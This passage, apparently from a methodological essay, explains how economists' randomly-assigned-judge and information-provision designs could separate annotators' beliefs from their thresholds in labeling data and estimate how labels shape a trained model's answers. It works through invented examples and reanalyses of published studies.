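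*Who and What?* gives little support for the idea that annotators' characteristics explain most disagreement, or for surveying annotators and subtracting the effects of age, gender and politics to see what is left. Its models of four datasets of harmful language include a separate baseline for each annotator and each item, and pull weak effects toward zero. In two of the datasets, one of hate speech ratings from 1,385 annotators and one of offensiveness ratings from 262, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of the offensiveness ratings did find such effects, but it had no baseline for each annotator, so individual rating habits could appear as group effects. Combinations of characteristics sometimes mattered. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings on average than younger ones, while the pattern was reversed among liberals.

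In a third dataset, of toxic comments, only two characteristics had a clear effect by themselves in all three samples. These were how comfortable the annotator was with seeing that particular comment and whether she thought it should be removed. Asking these questions is close to asking for the label again, so the answers predict the label well but don't explain it. The method can also pull the estimate of a real effect toward zero. Still, adjusting for the usual demographic questions would leave most of the differences between individuals, and a researcher would have no reason to attribute what remains to belief.

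### Beliefs about the claim and beliefs about other annotators

Some researchers do ask annotators for their beliefs, but this can mean an annotator's belief about whether a claim is true, which is B here, or her belief about how other people will label it. Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, asked for beliefs about other people's labels. Their 810 Democratic and 780 Republican participants rated statements on controversial topics from 0 (definitely not an argument) to 1 (definitely an argument). In the larger of two experiments, each participant then gave an interval for the average rating that about 1,000 participants, half from each party, would give. The table shows the median ratings and the median midpoints of the intervals.

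| Statements and measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic statements, own rating | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Democratic statements, forecast of the average | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Republican statements, own rating | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Republican statements, forecast of the average | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The gap between the parties almost disappears in the forecasts. This result is encouraging for Jakobsen and colleagues' proposal to use forecasts as less biased labels, though they had chosen statements on which a pilot study found a partisan gap. The forecasts were not always accurate. Both parties' forecasts for the Democratic statements were well below the true average of around 0.7, partly because participants overestimated how skeptical Republicans would be.

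Using the forecasts to isolate the effect of B would be misleading. Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts nearly agree, but their own ratings do not, so a researcher who treated the forecasts as beliefs would wrongly conclude that the two parties see the statements alike. An annotator's forecast can also be far from their own belief about a factual claim. For example, Ben may give a probability of 0.02 to the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, yet correctly expect 70% of other annotators to call it true.

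Beliefs about other people can also affect labels directly. If a platform pays annotators for matching the majority, and Ben expects most of them to record "true" for a claim, he has a reason to do the same even if he is almost sure the claim is false. A model trained on his label would then learn something about how he expects others to label the claim. The researcher should avoid paying for agreement and word the belief question so that it is clearly about the claim.

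### Asking for a probability as well as a label

If Dana and Eli had each recorded a probability with their label, the researcher would have seen 0.6 twice and known that belief did not cause the disagreement. With labels on many claims, she could also estimate each person's threshold, the probability at which their labels switch from "false" to "true". She could set the threshold herself by telling annotators to answer "true" whenever they think a claim is more likely true than false. Some annotators may not follow that instruction, but she could compare their labels with their probabilities to see who does.

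Two people with the same belief may state different probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.7, and some people write 0.5 when they mean that they have no idea. Economists often address these problems with payments that reward honest reports. For example, a researcher could pay a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to (p − W)², where p is the stated probability and W is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For someone whose actual belief is B, the expected penalty is proportional to B(1 − p)² + (1 − B)p². This is smallest when p = B, so she maximizes her expected payment by stating her actual belief.

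But this payment requires the researcher to know W, and she usually doesn't. She could mix in some claims that she has checked and pay only for those, as long as annotators can't recognize them. Forecasts of other people's ratings don't have this problem, since the researcher collects those ratings anyway. Jakobsen and colleagues could therefore offer a bonus for narrow intervals that contained the true average. The bonus made no noteworthy difference to the forecasts. This gives some hope that unpaid answers are usable, although nobody in that experiment stated a probability that a claim was true.

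Asking annotators for a probability may also change their labels. An annotator who has just written 0.6 may feel obliged to answer "true" when she would otherwise have answered "false". The researcher could check for this by asking a random half of the annotators for a probability and comparing the labels of the two halves.

Even perfectly honest probabilities would measure belief without varying it at random, so comparing annotators would still be observational. People who find a claim appealing may believe it more readily and also need less certainty before they accept it. Labels would then rise more steeply with stated probability across annotators than they would if a single annotator's belief changed.

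### Choosing items on which values matter little

A researcher could instead choose items on which people's values have little bearing, such as the boiling point of water or the year of a treaty. Few people care which answer is right, so a stable disagreement is more likely to come from what they believe. The experiments by van der Velden and colleagues support this to some extent, since politics had almost no effect when a sentence stated the party's position. However, respondents seldom disagreed about those sentences. Clear items produce few disagreements to study, and on harder items people begin to fill in missing information in different ways.

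Using factual items doesn't remove the annotators' thresholds either. Eli can be as cautious about a boiling point as about anything else, and he and Dana can disagree at 0.6 without feeling strongly about the claim. Some factual subjects are also politically charged. Jakobsen and colleagues tested the statement that carbon dioxide makes up 72% of greenhouse gas emissions and that these emissions are a major contributor to global warming. It contains no moral claim, but in a pilot with 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans, the two groups differed over whether it was an argument. The researcher would need to test factual items for such divisions.

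Neutral items are also less relevant to many of the labels developers collect, which concern matters where facts and values are mixed, such as whether medical advice is safe. Belief may affect labels for medical advice less than labels for boiling points, because caution matters more for medical advice. A result from neutral items would still show that the method works and that belief affects labels.

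### Randomizing the evidence that annotators see

The most direct solution is to change annotators' beliefs rather than rely on existing differences between people. The researcher keeps the claim the same and randomly chooses which annotators also receive a short document that supports it. The document can't alter whether the claim is true, so W stays fixed. Because the choice is random, annotators with and without the document have the same values, thresholds, skill and habits on average. Economists call something like the document an instrument, a source of as-good-as-random variation in a cause that they use to estimate the cause's effect.

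Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators state a probability and then give a label.

| Group | Mean stated probability | "True" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.40 | 35% |
| With the document | 0.65 | 55% |
| Difference | 0.25 | 20 percentage points |

The document raises the mean stated probability by 0.25 and the share of "true" labels by 0.20. Dividing the change in labels by the change in belief gives 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, so raising the stated probability by ten percentage points raises the share of "true" labels by about eight. With 200 annotators in each group and one label from each, the standard error of the 0.20 is about 0.05. If the change in belief were known exactly, the ratio would have a standard error of about 0.2, so this sample would be large enough to distinguish 0.8 from zero but not from 0.6.

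The 0.8 is an average for the change in belief that this document produced, and it may not apply to other changes. Suppose everybody moved from exactly 0.40 to exactly 0.65. The 35% who answered "true" without the document would have thresholds below 0.40, the 20% who switched would have thresholds between 0.40 and 0.65, and the other 45% would have thresholds above 0.65. Dana, whose threshold is 0.5, would switch, and Eli, whose threshold is 0.7, would not. We can't tell from the experiment how the 45% would respond to stronger evidence, because nobody's belief rose above 0.65.

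With that caution, the ratio can help explain a disagreement between two people. Suppose Dana and Eli label a new set of similar claims, and Dana answers "true" to 70% of them and Eli to 50%, a gap of 0.20. If Dana's stated probabilities average 0.60 and Eli's average 0.50, their difference in belief would account for about 0.08 of that gap, which is the ratio of 0.8 multiplied by the 0.10 difference in their averages. Differences in thresholds, effort and their reading of the guidelines would account for the other 0.12. This calculation assumes that both respond to a change in belief as the average annotator did, and that their stated probabilities are accurate reports of what they believe. The calculation is a derivation, and no published study appears to have carried it out.

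Researchers have, however, randomized the context that annotators see. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers decide whether a tweet's author supported Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump in the 2016 election. Each of 562 tweets appeared in six versions. One showed the tweet alone, and the others added either part of the author's profile, the full profile, two earlier tweets, two earlier political tweets or the author's party registration. Each worker saw 40 tweets, with the versions distributed at random, and every version of a tweet received at least three labels. The experiment therefore varied the evidence about an author's preference, while the preference itself stayed the same.

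The majority labels from the six versions agreed on only 43% of the tweets. Some of that disagreement would arise by chance, since a majority might rest on just three people. But the versions also differed systematically. Annotators who saw little context often chose the neutral option for authors who had a clear preference by the researchers' statistical estimate. Annotators who knew the author's party often inferred a preference when the tweet gave no sign of one. The researchers read 90 of the disputed tweets and concluded that annotators who saw the party were often wrong because they paid too little attention to the text.

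Joseph and colleagues' experiment shows that evidence can change labels, which corresponds to the 0.20 in the worked example. It provides no equivalent of the 0.25, because they didn't ask annotators how likely they thought it was that an author supported Trump. The mix of versions that workers saw had no significant effect on how long they took, which makes it less likely that some contexts led them to work harder. This is only a partial check on effort, because time doesn't fully measure attention.

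Naming the party had a similar effect in the experiments by van der Velden and colleagues. In an unplanned analysis, vague wording reduced correct answers by about 45 percentage points when respondents saw the party's name and by about 30 when they saw "X". The name gave respondents real information about what the party probably wanted, but it may also have led them to label what the party thought instead of what the sentence said. If so, their labels changed partly because they were answering a different question, and dividing that change by the change in belief would give the wrong figure.

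The ratio of 0.8 is a belief effect only if the document affects labels solely through belief, an assumption economists call the exclusion restriction. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how badly this assumption can fail, although its clearest results concern AI models that label text and images. The researchers wrote guidelines for 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kick the bucket", which can be literal or figurative. The label was supposed to depend on the sentence alone. They then showed 13 models each sentence without an image, with an image of the correct reading, and with an image of the opposite reading, and told the models to ignore the images.

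An image of the correct reading changed 20.5% of the models' labels, and a misleading one changed 19.4%. Where the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were toward what the images showed, which is not what we would expect if the images had persuaded the models. The presence of an image mattered more than its content. In a study of belief, a change like this would count in the numerator of the ratio even though the labeler's beliefs had not changed.

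Omar and colleagues leave open whether people react in the same way. Six human annotators, in two groups of three, labeled the sentences, and they saw each sentence with either the correct image or the misleading one, never both. In the group that didn't know the purpose of the study, agreement was 0.62 for sentences with correct images and 0.52 for those with misleading images, but with 50 sentences of each kind, the difference could easily be chance.

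A researcher can look for such side effects by giving some annotators an irrelevant document of the same length. Suppose this document leaves the mean stated probability at 0.40 but raises "true" labels from 35% to 40%, perhaps because annotators with something to read take more care and click the default "false" less often. If the supporting document has the same side effect, five of the 20 percentage points it adds to "true" labels are unrelated to belief, and the estimate falls to 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The researcher could also compare a document that supports the claim with an equally long one that opposes it, so that the effects of extra reading largely cancel.

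Neither comparison accounts for annotators who guess what the researcher wants. Annotators who read a document supporting a claim may infer that "true" is the expected answer and give it without being persuaded. They may also adjust their stated probabilities, which would make both parts of the ratio wrong and could leave the ratio too high or too low. Telling annotators that their document was chosen at random and that some documents are misleading weakens the hint, but it also gives them less reason to believe what they read. If stated probabilities then rise by only 0.02, the ratio divides the change in labels by 0.02, which multiplies any error in that change by 50.

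Documents may also change annotators' thresholds for accepting a claim. An article arguing that a drug is safe might mention patients who died after taking a different drug, and so make annotators more afraid of accepting a false claim. The researcher should therefore limit the document to evidence about the claim and leave out the stakes. Deciding whether the documents should be accurate is harder. Accurate documents will mostly move beliefs toward the facts, but the danger with a human simulator comes from false beliefs. The researcher may therefore need some misleading documents, and would have to correct the annotators' false beliefs afterwards.

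If she later trains a model on the labels, its input must not include the documents, or the evidence could affect the model's answers directly, as a hacked camera could. She could train one model on labels from annotators who saw the supporting documents and another on labels from annotators who did not, giving both models the same claims as input. Any difference between their answers, beyond the variation between training runs, would come from the labels. It would be an effect of belief only to the extent that the documents changed the labels by changing the annotators' beliefs.

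## What can be borrowed from studies of randomly assigned judges?

Economists have a well-developed method for learning from decision-makers who disagree. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey compared trial judges who received their cases at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%, so whether someone went to prison depended partly on which judge they happened to get. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use such differences to estimate the effects of decisions about bail, foster care, patents and other matters. Economists call this method a leniency design. A decision-maker's leniency is the share of all her cases in which she gives a particular decision, such as "release" or "grant".

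Annotators who receive items at random are in a similar position to these judges. But studies of judges measure how decisions affect people afterwards, which can be done without knowing why judges decide differently, whereas isolating the effect of annotators' beliefs requires knowing why their labels differ. The leniency design is therefore better suited to measuring how labels affect a trained model than how beliefs affect labels.

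### Two patent examiners and a coin

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, explain the method with an example about patents. A researcher wants to know whether getting a patent leads a startup to file more patent applications later. If she compares startups that got a patent with startups that didn't, she will probably overstate the effect. This selection problem arises because a startup with excellent scientists is more likely to get its first patent, and would have filed more applications later even without it.

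Let x be 1 if the patent office grants the startup's application and 0 if it refuses, and let y be the number of applications the startup files later. Then

y = γ + βx + ε,

where γ is the average number of later applications after a refusal, β is the number that a patent adds, and ε is everything else that makes one startup file more than another. An ordinary regression of y on x gives the wrong β because x and ε tend to rise together.

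Now suppose the office flips a coin to send each application to one of two examiners, one soft and one tough. The coin has no connection with the quality of the scientists, so the two examiners receive equally good startups on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the soft examiner grants 70% of her applications and the tough one 50%, and that their startups later file 2.5 and 2.3 applications on average. For every 100 startups, the soft examiner grants 20 more patents, and the startups file 20 more applications. Each extra patent therefore led to one extra application. In general,

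β = (difference in average y between the examiners) / (difference in their grant rates).

The examiner is the instrument, and the ratio is reliable under three assumptions. Assignment must be random, so that the startups are comparable. The examiners must have different grant rates, which economists call relevance, since otherwise the ratio's denominator is zero. An examiner must also affect later applications only by granting or refusing the patent, which is called the exclusion restriction. If the soft examiner also gave startups good advice, the ratio would wrongly count the benefits of that advice as an effect of the patent. An examiner's speed might also matter, because an early decision reduces a startup's uncertainty. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest checking for this by replacing y with the length of the review.

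If patents help some startups more than others, the ratio is the average effect for the startups whose patent depended on which examiner they got. This interpretation also requires monotonicity, which here means the tough examiner never grants an application that the soft one would refuse.

### From labels to a model's answers

For labeling, the annotator can take the place of the examiner, the label that of the patent, and the trained model's answer that of the later applications. Suppose a researcher divides 2,000 claims at random between Dana and Eli, who label 1,000 each. Dana labels 70% of hers "true" and Eli 50% of his. The researcher trains one model on all the labels and then asks it about the same claims. It answers "true" to 62% of Dana's claims and 52% of Eli's, so the ratio is

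(0.62 − 0.52) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

Among claims that Dana and Eli would label differently, changing a label from "false" to "true" thus raises the chance that the model answers "true" by an average of 50 percentage points. The ratio would be zero for a direct translator, because Dana's and Eli's claims are equally likely to be true, and 1 for a model that always repeated the label it was trained on.

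The following table shows one way in which these percentages could arise.

| Claims | Share of all claims | "True" from the model if Dana labeled them | "True" from the model if Eli labeled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would label "true" | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| Only Dana would label "true" | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Both would label "false" | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| All | 100% | 62% | 52% |

With one label per claim, the researcher can't sort the claims into these rows. If she compares claims by label, she finds that the model answers "true" to 88% of those labeled "true" and 10% of those labeled "false", a gap of 78 points. This gap is misleading for the same reason as the startup comparison. Claims that both annotators accept are usually true, and the model might have answered "true" to them whatever the label.

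The estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08 if the claims are independent. It excludes any effect a label has on the model's answers to other claims.

The exclusion restriction is plausible here because the developer decides what goes into the training data. If the model is trained only on claims and labels, replacing Eli with Dana can affect the answer only by changing labels. Some training methods break this condition by design. *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022) describes an image classifier that receives each annotator's identity, reaction time and experience during training, which may help it learn whose labels are reliable. With such a model, Dana and Eli could give the same label and still affect the answer differently. The condition would also fail if the developer trained the model on annotators' written comments or discarded the labels of people who worked too fast.

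A second route of this kind doesn't always bias the estimate. Chyn and colleagues discuss judges who set bail and also decide whether a defendant gets a public defender. The ratio mixes the two effects if judges who release more defendants also appoint more defenders. It still gives the effect of release if the two habits are unrelated across judges, a condition known as "average exclusion". For annotators, this would mean that lenient ones don't write systematically different comments from strict ones.

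A researcher who controls the labels can avoid most of these difficulties by randomizing the labels directly. She could flip a coin to decide whether a claim enters the training data as "true" or "false", then compare the model's answers. About 170 randomized claims would give the same precision as the 2,000 that Dana and Eli labeled, because the coin changes the label far more often than a change of annotator does. She should randomize only a small part of the training data, since training entirely on coin flips would not teach a model to rely on labels. She could also have both annotators label every claim and flip a coin to choose between their labels where they disagree, so that every label in the training data is one that a person gave.

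An instrument is therefore most useful for records of past work, when a company assigned its annotators at random, trained a model on their labels and will not train it again. In machine learning, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) has already adapted the idea to such records. It uses the random assignment of decision-makers as an instrument when outcomes are known for only some cases. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

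The experiment that comes closest to covering the whole path from random assignment to a model's answers varied the task's screen layout instead of the annotator. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts of a task about offensive language and hate speech. One layout put both questions on a single screen, and the others separated them. All five groups labeled the same 3,000 tweets, with three labels per tweet in each group. The share of "offensive" labels ranged from 51.6% with the single screen to 59.0% when annotators judged all their tweets for offensive language before judging them for hate speech.

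Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's labels and tested the models on tweets left out of training. For offensive language, the single-screen model's agreement with the other models was 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the other models' agreement with one another was 0.86 to 0.90. The single-screen labels had also differed most from the rest, so the difference between models probably comes from the labels rather than from chance in training. For hate speech, no layout stood out in the models' predictions. The models were trained only on tweets and labels, so the layout could affect their predictions only through the labels. The experiment therefore supports the claim that differences in labels change a model's answers, but it doesn't test the effect of belief, because moving a question to another screen gives annotators no new information about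 a tweet.

### From beliefs to labels

The leniency design could also help estimate the earlier step, the effect of belief on the label. The choice of annotator would be the instrument for belief, and the label would be the outcome. But Dana and Eli differ in more than belief, so the exclusion restriction is doubtful even if the researcher assigns claims at random.

In Chyn and colleagues' model of bail, a judge detains a defendant if she thinks the probability of misconduct before trial is at least b/(a + b + c). The term a is how bad she considers releasing someone who then offends, b is how bad she considers detaining someone who would not have offended, and c is how good she considers detaining someone who would have. Two judges may decide differently because they have different information, because one interprets it better, or because they weigh these outcomes differently. The rule is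 much like the threshold rule for annotators. In a study of detention, differences in judges' probability estimates and differences in their thresholds work equally well, because a week in jail is the same for the defendant whether the judge was pessimistic or just cautious.

In a study of belief, mixing these differences gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, Dana's stated probabilities averaged 0.60 and Eli's 0.50, and they labeled 70% and 50% of claims "true". Using the annotator as an instrument for belief gives 0.20/0.10 = 2, so an increase of ten percentage points in belief would appear to raise "true" labels by 20 points. The experiment with randomly assigned documents gave a ratio of 0.8. If that ratio applies to Dana and Eli, belief explains 0.08 of the gap between their labels, and other differences explain the remaining 0.12. Those other differences raise the leniency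 ratio to 0.8 + 0.12/0.10 = 2, which is two and a half times the correct value. Labeling more claims would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias. The bias would be larger if their beliefs were closer together. If their average beliefs were only 0.02 apart and the other differences still contributed 0.12, the ratio would be 0.8 + 0.12/0.02 = 6.8.

Differences in effort can produce the same error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who considers each item carefully with some fixed probability and otherwise labels it at random. Suppose two annotators have identical beliefs and thresholds and would each label 80% of claims "true" if they paid attention. If one is always careful and the other is careful half the time and flips a coin otherwise, the first will label 80% "true" and the second 65%, a 15-point gap caused only by effort.

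A large pool of annotators might help, because differences in caution and effort could average out. This would again require average exclusion, meaning that annotators with higher average beliefs are no less cautious, and no more or less careful, than the rest. A researcher who has estimated each annotator's threshold could check whether it is related to the annotator's average belief. But Chyn and colleagues consider average exclusion a strong condition that needs separate justification in each setting. It would fail here if people who believe claims more readily also want less proof.

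Randomly assigning a document for annotators to read, instead of randomly assigning the annotators, avoids this problem. Economists run many studies of this kind, called information provision experiments. In *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, Balla-Elliott (2023) describes a causal chain in which random assignment affects the information a person sees, which affects her belief, which affects what she does. In one experiment, researchers told a random group of German workers what similar workers earned. They then examined how workers' beliefs about the pay they could get elsewhere affected their plans to ask for a raise or look for another job.

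Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, warn that the information in these studies may affect behavior through emotions as well as beliefs, and may change several beliefs at once. A document about a drug's safety might also make an annotator think that the drug works better, which could influence her label even if the item is only about safety. Their analysis suggests comparing two documents that shift beliefs about the drug's effectiveness equally but give different evidence about its safety.

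The ratio from such an experiment also gives more weight to people whose beliefs change more. Suppose a document raises the stated probabilities of poorly informed annotators by 0.40 and those of an equally large group of well-informed annotators by 0.10. If "true" labels rise by 20 percentage points in both groups, the overall ratio is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, as in the earlier experiment. But the ratio is 0.5 for the poorly informed group and 2 for the well-informed group, so the average effect per person is 1.25. When Balla-Elliott reanalyzed six published experiments, the average effect was larger than the standard estimate in five of them, and more than twice as large in two. His explanation is that people whose decisions depend heavily on a belief tend to inform themselves beforehand, so new information hardly changes their beliefs. If annotators do the same, a ratio of 0.8 would understate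 how much belief affects the average annotator's labels.

### Many annotators with few labels each

Labeling projects often employ hundreds of people, and the simplest version of the leniency design can then fail even if all its assumptions hold. Suppose a researcher has a large pool of annotators, half like Dana and half like Eli, and wants to estimate how labels affect the model's answers. The standard tool is two-stage least squares, which first calculates each annotator's rate of "true" labels, then uses only the differences in those rates to relate the model's answers to the labels.

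An annotator's measured rate includes the label whose effect the researcher wants to estimate, which biases the estimate. If every annotator labels one claim, each rate is 0% or 100% and is identical to the label. Two-stage least squares then gives 0.78, the same as the misleading comparison of claims labeled "true" with claims labeled "false". With more labels per annotator, each label has less influence on the rate, but some of the bias remains.

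Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for its size:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ (bias of ordinary regression) / ((1 − R²) × E[F]).

R² is the share of the variation in labels that the annotators' true rates explain, and it is usually close to zero. The first-stage F statistic compares the differences between annotators' rates with those chance alone would produce. If annotators have identical true rates, its expected value, E[F], is 1 and the method removes none of the bias. If E[F] is 10, roughly a tenth of the bias remains.

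In the pool of Danas and Elis, annotators' true rates have a variance of 0.01, and the labels from a single annotator have an average variance of 0.23. With m labels per person, E[F] is therefore about 1 + 0.01m/0.23, or 1 + m/23. The next table applies the rule of thumb, assuming that the true effect is 0.5 for every claim and the ordinary regression gives 0.78.

| Labels per annotator | E[F] | Expected estimate from two-stage least squares |
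|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 0.53 |

Kern and colleagues gave each annotator at most 50 tweets, so this bias could easily matter in a realistic project. Hiring twice as many annotators to do 50 labels each would reduce the standard error but not the bias, so the wrong estimate would look more certain. *Who and What?* suggests that annotators differ mostly on particular items. If so, their overall rates can be close together, which keeps F low, and the bias may be worse than in the table.

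The remedy is to measure a labeler's leniency for each claim using only the other claims they labeled. If Dana labeled 50 claims, her rate for any one of them is calculated from the other 49. Her label on that claim then can't affect the instrument, which removes the bias. More than 90% of the studies in Chyn and colleagues' survey use some version of this method.

Leaving a claim out of the leniency estimate is more complicated when assignment is random only within groups. A company might assign medical claims at random among doctors and legal claims at random among lawyers. The researcher must then compare each doctor with the other doctors, usually by subtracting the group's average rate. But if that average includes the omitted claim, the claim's label affects the instrument again, and the bias usually returns in the opposite direction. The unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator,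 or UJIVE, prevents this by estimating the annotator's leniency relative to her group entirely from other claims. If the company assigns claims in batches, the researcher should leave out the whole batch, so each annotator needs more than one batch.

Many researchers also discard a result if F is below 10, but Chyn and colleagues advise against this. In one of their simulations, 100 judges with nearly identical leniency each decided 100 cases, so a sample passed the cutoff only when chance exaggerated the differences between judges. In those samples, tests using a leave-one-out estimate rejected the true effect about half the time, rather than the intended 5%.

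### The patent study, revisited

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how much these choices matter by reanalyzing a 2020 study of startups by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist. The data cover 32,514 startups' first patent applications, of which the patent office granted 65%. Many of the office's specialist units assign applications in a roughly random way, either by the last digit of the serial number or to the next available examiner. The researchers therefore compared examiners within the same unit and year. They also checked whether examiners' leniency was related to eight existing characteristics of the startups and their applications. Only one relationship was statistically significant at the 5% level, and leniency was almost unrelated to earlier venture capital funding.

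The table shows the estimated effect of a patent on the probability of each later outcome, with standard errors in parentheses. The original leniency measure used examiners' approval rates from earlier periods.

| Later outcome | UJIVE | Original leniency measure | Two-stage least squares with every examiner | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files another application | 0.173 (0.055) | 0.265 (0.023) | 0.232 (0.016) | 0.234 (0.006) |
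| Gets another patent | 0.259 (0.050) | 0.250 (0.020) | 0.240 (0.014) | 0.223 (0.005) |
| Has a later patent cited | 0.183 (0.049) | 0.210 (0.020) | 0.173 (0.014) | 0.164 (0.005) |

Patents still appear to increase later innovation on every measure, so the main conclusion of the 2020 study holds. The estimated effect on filing another application falls by about a third, from 26.5 to 17.3 percentage points, while the effect on getting another patent hardly changes. As the theory predicts, the two-stage least squares estimate lies between the UJIVE and ordinary regression estimates for five of the six outcomes that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined. The exception is the logarithm of the number of later applications.

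The standard errors change more consistently than the estimates. UJIVE's standard errors are three to four times as large as those from two-stage least squares with every examiner, and more than twice as large as those from the original leniency measure. For filing another application, UJIVE's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.28, which includes the other three estimates. The reanalysis is therefore stronger evidence that the earlier methods overstated their precision than that the original estimate of 0.265 was wrong.

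## Do annotators differ in strictness or in which claims they believe?

Dana and Eli hold the same beliefs, but Eli records "true" less often because he needs to be more certain first. Two other annotators might record "true" equally often yet believe quite different claims. The leniency design compares annotators by how often they record "true", so it suits Dana and Eli but can fail badly for annotators who believe different claims.

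The monotonicity assumption rules out such failures. It requires that, for any two annotators a and a′, either L(i, a) ≥ L(i, a′) for every claim i, or L(i, a) ≤ L(i, a′) for every claim i. If one annotator is more lenient than another on one claim, she must be at least as lenient on all the others.

Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, restate this assumption in a form that the economist Edward Vytlacil proved equivalent in 2002. Applied to labels, monotonicity holds exactly when a single rule could have produced everyone's labels:

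L(i, a) = 1 if s(i) > t(a), and 0 otherwise.

Here s(i) is a score for the claim that is the same for all annotators, and t(a) is the annotator's cutoff. This rule implies monotonicity, since any claim that clears Eli's cutoff also clears Dana's lower one. Conversely, under monotonicity a stricter annotator accepts only claims that a more lenient one also accepts, so the number of annotators who would accept a claim can serve as its score. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) explain in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* that monotonicity requires judges to rank cases alike and disagree only about the cutoff.

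This describes differences in belief poorly. In the earlier rule for labels, each annotator compared her own belief, B(i, a), with her cutoff. Replacing B(i, a) with s(i) can account for an annotator who finds every claim a little more probable than others do, but not for one who finds only particular claims more probable.

Two annotators' labels can satisfy monotonicity even if one of them holds a false belief. Ana accepts every claim that Ben accepts, plus the 20 that repeat her misconception, so she looks like a more lenient version of him. If Ben also has a misconception, and ten of the 20 plainly false claims repeat it, Ana accepts 80 claims and Ben accepts 70. They disagree on 30, including ten that Ben accepts and Ana rejects, so no single ranking of the claims fits both sets of labels. Monotonicity therefore doesn't prove that two people have the same beliefs, although a stable violation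 does prove that they differ in more than a general cutoff.

### Two partisans with the same leniency

Suppose Fay supports the government and Gus supports the opposition. They judge 100 contested claims about the government's record, such as that a tax cut created jobs, and each believes only the claims that favor their own side.

| Claims | Number | "True" from Fay | "True" from Gus |
|---|---|---|---|
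| Favor the government | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Favor the opposition | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Both annotators have a leniency of 0.50, yet they disagree on every claim. The average annotator effect is zero because effects of 1 and −1 cancel, and the leniency estimate is undefined because its denominator is zero.

With one label per claim, a researcher might not be able to distinguish Fay and Gus from two people who agree about everything. Suppose a model trained on their labels answers "true" to 90% of the claims labeled "true" and 30% of those labeled "false", whichever side the claims favor. Fay's claims and Gus's claims then have the same rate of "true" labels and the same rate of "true" answers, just as they would if the two believed the same claims. Kolesár and colleagues point out more generally that data with one judge per case don't depend on how different judges' decisions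 on the same case would be related.

A small difference in leniency can be worse than none, because it produces an estimate. Suppose 55 of the claims favor the government, so Fay's leniency is 0.55 and Gus's is 0.45. Suppose also that changing a label from "false" to "true" raises the chance that the model answers "true" by 0.4 for claims that favor the government and by 0.6 for the others. Giving the claims to Fay instead of Gus adds 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 to the model's rate of "true" answers and subtracts 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The leniency estimate is therefore

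(0.22 − 0.27) / (0.55 − 0.45) = −0.5.

This estimate implies that labeling a claim "true" makes the model less likely to answer "true", although the actual effect is positive for every claim. The estimate is wrong because annotators hold opposed beliefs and the effect differs between claims. If the effect were 0.6 for all claims, the estimate would be 0.6.

Judges with similar approval rates can also disagree about whom to approve. *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals, where a second judge's decision provides a check on the first. Norris estimated that judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree about 13% of all claimants. A later version of the paper puts disagreement at 17% of appeals or more. The average approval rate was only 14%, so two judges who each approved that share could disagree on at most 28% of appeals.

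### Judges who vote on the same case

Norris had to infer disagreement, but some courts record it directly because several judges vote on each case. Sigstad used such votes in *Monotonicity among Judges* (American Economic Review, 2026), the closest existing study of disagreement within cases. He ranked the judges on each panel by how often they voted for the prosecution. A case violates strict monotonicity if a judge ranked as more lenient votes for the prosecution while one ranked as stricter votes for the defendant.

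| | São Paulo Appeal Court | Brazilian Superior Court | US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges per case | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Cases | 1,306 | 76 | 1,516 |
| Cases that violate strict monotonicity | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| Cases that violate average monotonicity | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| Sum of negative weights | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Disagreements between two judges that run against their usual order | 16% | 20% | 10% |

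These are shares of split cases only. In São Paulo, for example, a case reaches five judges only after the first three have split. The shares of all cases would be lower, because unanimous votes can't violate monotonicity.

The percentages for strict monotonicity are high partly because a case counts as a violation if even one pair of judges is out of order, and five judges form ten pairs while nine form 36. In the cases with violations, about two pairs were out of order in the Brazilian courts and about three in the US Supreme Court. The last row of the table is a better guide to disagreements between two people. In 80% to 90% of the judges' disagreements, the judge who is usually stricter was the stricter one again. The equivalent figure is 67% for Ana and Ben, who each have one misconception, and 55% for Fay and Gus in the uneven example.

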